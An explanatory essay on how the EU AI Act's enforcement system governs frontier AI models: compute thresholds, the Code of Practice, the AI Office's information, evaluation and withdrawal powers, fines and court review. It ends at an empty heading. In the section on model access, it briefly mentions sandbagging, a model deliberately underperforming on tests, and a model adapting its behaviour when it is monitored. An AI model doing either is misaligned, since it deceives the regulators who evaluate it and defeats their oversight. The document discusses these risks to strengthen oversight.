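# Can the EU AI Act's enforcement system govern frontier AI risk in practice?

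## What does the AI Act ask of frontier developers, and who enforces it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. It applies directly in all 27 member states and also binds companies based elsewhere, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, once they offer their models in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for the most capable models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the Act, amended it in July 2026 and moved several of its dates.

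Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank decide on a loan. A lighter rule requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other uses face little or no new regulation.

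A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, and it is the most important chapter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The Act's category for these models is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

### Models and systems

A model is the trained network. It counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A system is the working product that takes an input and produces a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. A chatbot app, for example, is a system that combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to other software. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on the same model, that tool is a different system, and the firm, not the model's developer, is its provider.

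The distinction between models and systems determines which duties apply and which regulator is in charge. A developer that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties, because under a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has also placed the model on the market.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for a "general-purpose" model, so the European Commission has supplied one in guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is low by frontier standards, since developers typically use that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.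 It is also only indicative, so a model that exceeds it may still be too narrow to qualify, and a versatile model may qualify with less computation.

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes, so in practice the duties mostly stay with the original developer. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

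### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. They concern paperwork and copyright more than safety. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
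- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

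A second tier of obligations applies to those models. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware it is stored on from attack, which in practice mainly means preventing theft.

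The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or because of effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main kinds as loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

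Article 55 sets no numbers, lists no required tests, bans no capabilities and specifies no level of risk above which a provider must withhold a model. It relies on general terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art". That is defensible in a field where test methods become outdated within months, but it means that what the upper tier requires depends on documents outside the statute and on how strictly the AI Office interprets them.

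### How a model enters the upper tier

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the FAQ explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

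The presumption starts a procedure under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers budget their computing power in advance, so notification should often come well before a model is finished. The notification serves as an early warning, and the provider does not have to wait for an answer.

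When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider gains little by arguing only to win time.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it. It can also do so on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to a European Commission Q&A, these criteria include the model's capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also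 ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The weak point in this arrangement is the threshold, which has been fixed since 2023, while the category it defines follows the most advanced models of the day. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex in April, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

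Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical change makes this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, which it adopts alone but which the Parliament or the Council can veto. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities, but listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* fact page describes the threshold as under review, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

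An outdated compute threshold can fail in two ways. As training runs grow, it covers more models that are well behind the frontier, and each takes up some of the AI Office's attention. Better algorithms also let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, so their models can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second. The Commission would then have to rely more on designating models itself, which requires it to know about models whose developers have not notified it.

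### The Code of Practice

Because the statutory duties are so general, most large developers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with many interested parties. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with models in the upper tier. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

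The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. In EU product law, a company that follows an official harmonised standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must start by assuming that it complies. The Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office can still reject that argument. Harmonised standards will take over this role once they exist.

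Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025), and no Chinese laboratory is on the list.

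Developers that refuse to sign have the same duties as those that sign, but they must persuade the Commission that they meet them by "alternative adequate means". Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for transparency and copyright. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi. The pattern of signatures is fairly favourable for regulating frontier risk, since the American companies with the strongest public models have all accepted the safety chapter. The gap is in open-weight models, where the leading Chinese developers have made no such commitment.

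### Who enforces what

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The Office has no separate legal identity, and the Act's references to it are references to the Commission. The institution that makes decisions about frontier models therefore also negotiates trade and sets industrial policy.

Several authorities share the supervision of AI systems. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines regulated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly all other systems, and the European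 Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that EU institutions use.

For example, the AI Office is responsible for both Anthropic's Claude model and the chatbot that Anthropic sells. If another company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, a national authority is responsible for the tool, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model. A national authority that needs information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Even where one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for systems in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and many of the systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

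Three other bodies have only advisory roles. The AI Board brings together the member states, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission announced the appointment of the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the panel's page on the Commission's website, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, and no more than three members may be nationals of the same country. The panel matters most for frontier models because its alerts can lead to a designation. The advisory forum draws more broadly on companies, universities and civil society, and gives permanent places to standardisation bodies and to EU agencies such as ENISA, the cybersecurity agency.

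### When the rules apply

The duties for model providers took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. Under the Act's original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the chapter on models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories who had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith.

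| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
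| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Digital Omnibus set the last two dates, citing missing standards and late national preparations. It did not postpone the duties for models. The extra time for older models has limited effect at the frontier, because the leading developers have released new flagship models since August 2025, and those had to comply from the start.

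Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access from a frontier developer, order it to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take its model off the EU market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page describes the AI Office's tool of first choice as "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office and developers discuss how the developers assess and reduce risk. The Office had held such talks throughout the preceding year, and the page states that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Commission can use its formal powers if the talks fail.

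Regulators often work like this, and it can be effective, but success is hard to judge from the statute or the fines imposed. Oversight of frontier AI works if a developer tests a model more thoroughly, repairs a safeguard or delays a release because the AI Office is there.

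## What can the AI Office do to a developer, step by step?

Suppose an American developer offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, so it has sent the AI Office a Model Report describing how it assessed and reduced the model's risks. In the report, the developer rated the model's hacking ability as moderate. Three months after release, a security firm publishes tests in which the model breaks into company networks with little human help. The AI Office raises the tests in its technical dialogue with the developer and gets vague answers.

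The AI Office can now use its formal powers, which are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a sequence escalating from questions to testing to orders. The Commission will probably use them in that order, but the law requires one step before another in only a few places.

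| Step | Legal provision | What must come first | The developer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | Nothing | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation to check compliance | Article 92(1)(a) | An information request that left gaps; consultation of the AI Board | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk | Article 92(1)(b) | Consultation of the AI Board | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
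| Request to meet documentation, copyright and representation duties | Article 93(1)(a) | Nothing | At least 10 working days to comment, unless urgent |
| Request to mitigate a systemic risk | Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation that raised serious concern | At least 10 working days to comment, unless urgent |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | Nothing | At least 10 working days to comment, unless urgent |
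| Interim measures | Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation | Urgency and a prima facie infringement | None in the provision itself |
| Fine | Article 101 | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond | At least 21 days for written observations |

### The request for information

The AI Office would probably start by sending the developer a formal request, as the Commission first did on 24 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, without evidence of a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its own work. In this case the Commission might ask for the raw results of the developer's hacking tests,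 the tools its testers gave the model, and the reasoning behind the "moderate" rating.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The law sets no minimum deadline. The developer can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. Outside lawyers may send the answers, but the developer remains fully responsible for them.

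A developer can break this duty without breaking any other. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". If a developer conceals a bad test result, the Commission can fine it for that even if the model meets every safety duty. This matters because the regulator gets most of its information from companies.

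### Testing the model

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For models with systemic risk, it can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without an earlier request for information. The article mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for such an investigation, but does not require one. In the imagined case, the AI Office could have started an evaluation after the security firm's report without first requesting information from the developer.

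In its response to the draft regulation, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked the Commission to make access to models a last resort, but the final text does not do so.

The Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends queries to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation is far more specific. Access may include:

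- the provider's internal access to the model;
- its source code;
- its weights, the numbers that training produces and that allow anyone with enough hardware to run the model;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during a test.

Access may include, but "is not limited to", everything the developer's employees have, so the testers could see more of the model than those employees do. The developer must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, because a slow connection could make a large series of tests impractical.

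The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had proposed a stricter test, under which access would have to be necessary and proportionate to the stated purpose. The developer could still invoke proportionality in court, because it is a general principle of EU law.

Commenters on the draft disagreed most sharply about access to model weights. BSA argued that weights are a prime target for state-backed thieves, that developers have a duty to guard them, and that controlled API access would be enough. It noted that the Code of Practice lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, took the opposite view. In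 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) pointed to tests of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing.

Uuk has the stronger argument about what an evaluation needs. Queries through an API could show that the model in the imagined case can hack, but if the model failed the tests, the AI Office would not know whether it lacked the ability or hid it. BSA's security concern is more about how the Commission uses the power. Each access decision sets its own conditions, and the regulation does not require the Commission to take a copy of the weights, so it could examine them on the developer's premises. Uuk also wanted explicit access to versions of a model without its safety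 measures, which show its full capabilities. The final text does not mention these versions, but employee-level access should include them if staff use them.

BSA raised a practical problem with access to infrastructure, which the final text does not resolve. Many developers run their models on another company's cloud and may have no right to give the Commission access to it. If the developer has released the weights, thousands of other organisations may host the model.

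The Commission can also make the developer disable logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA objects that Article 92 does not mention logging, and that without logs a developer cannot check whether the testers used its code and weights only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe adds that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. The March draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), but the final text includes only "disable". The companies' concern is reasonable where testers handle weights, since a theft would be harder to trace without logs. BSA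 proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol instead, and the Commission can still accept one.

The Commission may have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can choose them from a list it compiles after a public call, hire them through procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe questioned the impartiality of panel members, because alerting the AI Office to risks is one of the panel's main tasks. The regulation does not prevent someone who helped to raise an alert from testing the model afterwards.

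When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must check for contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and earlier evaluations for the Commission. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not disqualify them. Uuk contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts' employment in the pharmaceutical industry over the previous three years. But Uuk also proposed a lenient transition until August 2028, because few people are qualified to evaluate these models and many of them work for the developers.

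The Commission tightened these rules after the consultation. Experts must now declare their interests, and the developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert. The expert can lose the appointment over an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation and does not require the Commission to publish the results. It gives the developer no specific procedure for contesting the terms of access before having to comply. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association cited by PPC Land, argued in March that the lack of such a procedure conflicts with the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

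### Commitments, mitigation and withdrawal

If the evaluation confirms what the security firm found, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer about the next step. It could also have done so before requesting information or access, but the Act never requires it to. BSA had asked unsuccessfully for a mandatory dialogue before any request for access.

The developer can settle during the dialogue. Under *Article 93*, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In this case the developer might promise to block certain hacking requests, verify the identity of customers who want to make them and repeat its tests every month. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their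 conduct, without any finding that they broke the law. A settlement can reduce a risk within weeks, whereas a contested case may take years. The effect of a settlement depends on how precise the promises are and whether the AI Office can check them.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to treat the commitment as a measure it had requested or prove the underlying infringement.

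If the talks fail, the Commission can "request" three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate, and a developer that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can require the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative. If an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to mitigate that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the supply of the model in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

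Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can make the developer add a safeguard, but Article 93 lists no prior step for taking the whole model off the market. A court would still expect good evidence for such a severe measure, so an evaluation will usually come first. But if the evidence is already strong, the Commission does not have to wait for one.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to meet certain duties, but the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If the developer in this case had tested its model poorly, the Commission could not use that power to make it test again. It would have to carry out its own evaluation and then demand mitigation, restrict the model, or fine the developer for infringing Article 55. A recital that Springlex reproduces says the duties should be enforceable "inter alia" through requests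 for measures. This suggests that the drafters did not mean to leave a gap, but recitals only guide interpretation and cannot create a power.

The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission takes any of these measures. Article 94, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page reproduces, borrows this right from the EU's general law on product checks, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The Commission must give the developer at least 10 working days to comment. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must also state the exact grounds for any measure, communicate it without delay and explain how the developer can challenge it. Because the borrowed rule applies to "any measure, decision or order", the developer could argue that it also covers a decision demanding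 access to the model. That would partly answer AI & Partners' objection.

### Interim measures before proceedings open

Now suppose that events move faster. While the evaluation is still under way, criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in two member states. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens any proceedings for a fine. Three conditions apply:

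- the matter must be urgent;
- the urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- the Commission must have made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The measures can include preventing the model from "being made available on the market". In EU product law that phrase covers every commercial supply, so it should also apply to a model already on sale. Uuk suggested that the text confirm this and that the power continue after proceedings open, but the Commission adopted neither suggestion. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for a measure and contains no rule on whether one lapses when proceedings begin.

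This power may be unlawful. The AI Act never mentions interim measures against model providers. The Commission created the power in an implementing act, a type of secondary law that, as Lexis+ explains, exists to ensure a law is applied uniformly. Adding even non-essential elements to a law requires a delegated act. In *Parliament v Commission*, a 2014 case about the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may provide further detail but may not supplement or amend the law it implements.

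The Implementing Regulation names two articles of the AI Act as its legal bases, but on their wording neither supports the Article 5(3) power to order a model kept off the market well. Article 92(6) tells the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and such an order is not part of an evaluation. Article 101(6) calls for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Article 5(3) applies before such proceedings exist and adds a power over the developer rather than a safeguard for it. By contrast, the legislature wrote the power to order interim measures into the Digital Services Act itself, tied it to proceedings and required each measure to have a fixed duration.

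CCIA Europe made the legal objection in April. It argued that the AI Act and the law on product checks allow such measures only for AI systems. It also argued that a sudden ban would be unsafe because models are used in so many products, and that a ban may be unworkable for open-source models. It asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give companies a right to be heard. The Commission kept the provision. Uuk defended it by citing the precautionary principle and arguing that harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products that use it. That is a good argument for having the power, but it doesn't show that the Commission could give itself that power.

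Practising lawyers have said less about interim measures. The law firm CMS's client note, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), mentions them without questioning their legal basis. BSA's submission disputes the legal basis for switching off logs but does not discuss interim measures.

CCIA Europe overstates its case in one respect, because Article 93 does allow the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and lists no step that must come first. In urgent cases, Article 94 lets the Commission do so without a prior hearing. The Commission could therefore argue that Article 5(3) only describes how it will use an existing power in an emergency. The wording partly supports this, since the grounds for urgency closely follow those in the 2019 law on product checks. A recital of the Implementing Regulation also says that the Commission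 may "request measures" before it opens proceedings.

This defence works for an order to keep a model off the market, but much less well for other orders. In the hospital case, the Commission might prefer a milder order, such as disabling the model's ability to run code while leaving the rest available. Article 93 allows the Commission to demand mitigation only after an evaluation, so Article 5(3) would give it a new power by letting it skip that step. This power is the part of the provision most likely to fail in court.

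Penalties are another weakness. Article 101 allows fines when a provider ignores a measure "requested under Article 93", but it does not mention interim measures under the Implementing Regulation. The Commission would therefore be safer citing Article 93 in the order. If it did so and restricted the whole model, it would lose little if Article 5(3) were unavailable.

### The fine

Suppose the Commission decides to seek a fine as well. It opens proceedings, although it can use all its investigative powers before that. Under Article 101, it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did at least one of the following:

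- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, which include the safety duties in Article 55;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to the model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to all four grounds for a fine, including refusing information or access. Christoph gives a lower limit for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Act does not contain one.

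When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of commitments, including those in the Code of Practice. It has no clear power to impose a penalty that grows each day until a developer complies. Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but as Uuk pointed out in April, neither sets out when or how the Commission can impose them, or up to what amount. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but the final version of the Regulation does not. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights therefore risks a large fine, but no daily penalty to press it to comply.

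Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to submit written observations and evidence. The draft regulation allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases. The observations are limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer. BSA had requested both because competition cases have them and because a dispute over training methods or risk assessments may be hard to settle in writing.

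The developer also gets access to the Commission's file, but only after the preliminary findings are issued. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the developer. In the imagined case, the engineers who built the model might be unable to read all of the security firm's evidence against it. No one on the developer's side can see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove the infringement.

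Companies that build products on the model can complain to the AI Office, and the Commission must hear the complainant before closing a case that began with a complaint. Uuk asked for a rule to keep complainants' names confidential, because a developer could retaliate by cutting off a small customer. The final text contains no explicit protection.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it. The Commission faces no other deadline at any step. It can also reopen a closed case, for instance if the developer gave it misleading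 information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### Review by the EU courts

The developer normally has about two months to challenge the outcome before the General Court in Luxembourg, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts have their widest powers over fines. Under Article 101 they have "unlimited jurisdiction" and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

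For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw the model, the courts review only legality. They can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke procedural rules, misread the law or got the facts wrong. They traditionally allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, which could include whether a model's hacking ability amounts to a systemic risk. The developer could also use such a case to challenge Article 5(3), because EU law allows a company challenging a decision to argue that a general rule the decision relies on is unlawful.

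A developer's ability to challenge the earliest steps in court is less certain. The courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. A decision on access to a model should qualify, but Article 91 provides only for a "request" for information. In competition law, a company can refuse a simple request without being fined and can challenge a formal decision in court. Article 91 does not distinguish between the two, and since refusal can lead to a fine, the developer would have a strong argument that it can challenge the request at once.

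Challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. The developer would have to ask the court's president for a suspension and show that it has an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Courts rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable, because money can make up for it later. The model would probably stay off the EU market until the judgment, unless the developer could show that a withdrawal threatened its survival or would make it permanently lose its place in the market.

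## Is it a problem that no model needs approval before release?

The hacking model in the imagined case had been on sale for three months before the AI Office sent its first formal request. The AI Act lets providers decide when to release a model, and it gave the Office no earlier chance to approve or refuse this one. Under this approach, called ex post supervision, the regulator checks and corrects but does not approve models before release.

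The drafters took this approach from EU product law. A company that makes machinery or toys usually checks its own product against the legal requirements, declares that it complies and starts selling, and the authorities inspect later. The drafters also faced political pressure against stricter rules. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that underlie AI products and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final Act went further than they wanted, but it does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

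The Commission may be able to evaluate a model before release, but the provider does not have to hold the model back while the tests run. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The wording of Article 92 does not rule this out for a model the provider has already notified to the Commission, but the Act's exemption for testing and development before market placement makes it doubtful. To block a launch, the Commission would need a restriction under Article 93 or interim measures, whose legal basis is weak.

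### What the Code requires before release

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds several pre-release duties for companies that have signed it. The provider must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. The framework sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates of when the provider will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any it has built so far.

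The provider must then do a full risk assessment of each model, in which it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them with tests and threat scenarios, and compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. These criteria use risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed a capability or its safeguards fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

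The provider puts the results in the Model Report, where it must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer in the imagined case would therefore have had to tell the AI Office in advance what kind of evidence would overturn its "moderate" rating. The provider must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

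| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of it becoming known that it will |
| Confirm the framework | No later than four weeks after notification and no later than two weeks before market placement |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Complete the risk assessment and write the Model Report | Before market placement |
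| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of market placement, or up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay |
| Update the Model Report after a deliberate change to the model that undermines its risk justification | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Update the Model Report routinely | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |

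The AI Office does not have to respond at any of these points, and a provider can release its model without waiting for a response. "Confirming" the framework means only that the provider's own management has approved it. A provider that confirms its framework two weeks before launch and then takes all five business days to send it leaves the Office about a week to read it. The Model Report may arrive on launch day or three weeks later. The Office's silence does not count as approval, since the Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

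These duties are still substantial. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond existing industry practice. A developer that has to write down its reasons before a launch may find problems it would have missed, and the AI Office gets a record it can hold the developer to. The main weakness is that the developer writes the standard it must meet. Two developers with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions about release and both comply with the Code, if each could justify its criteria.

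### Harm that a later order cannot undo

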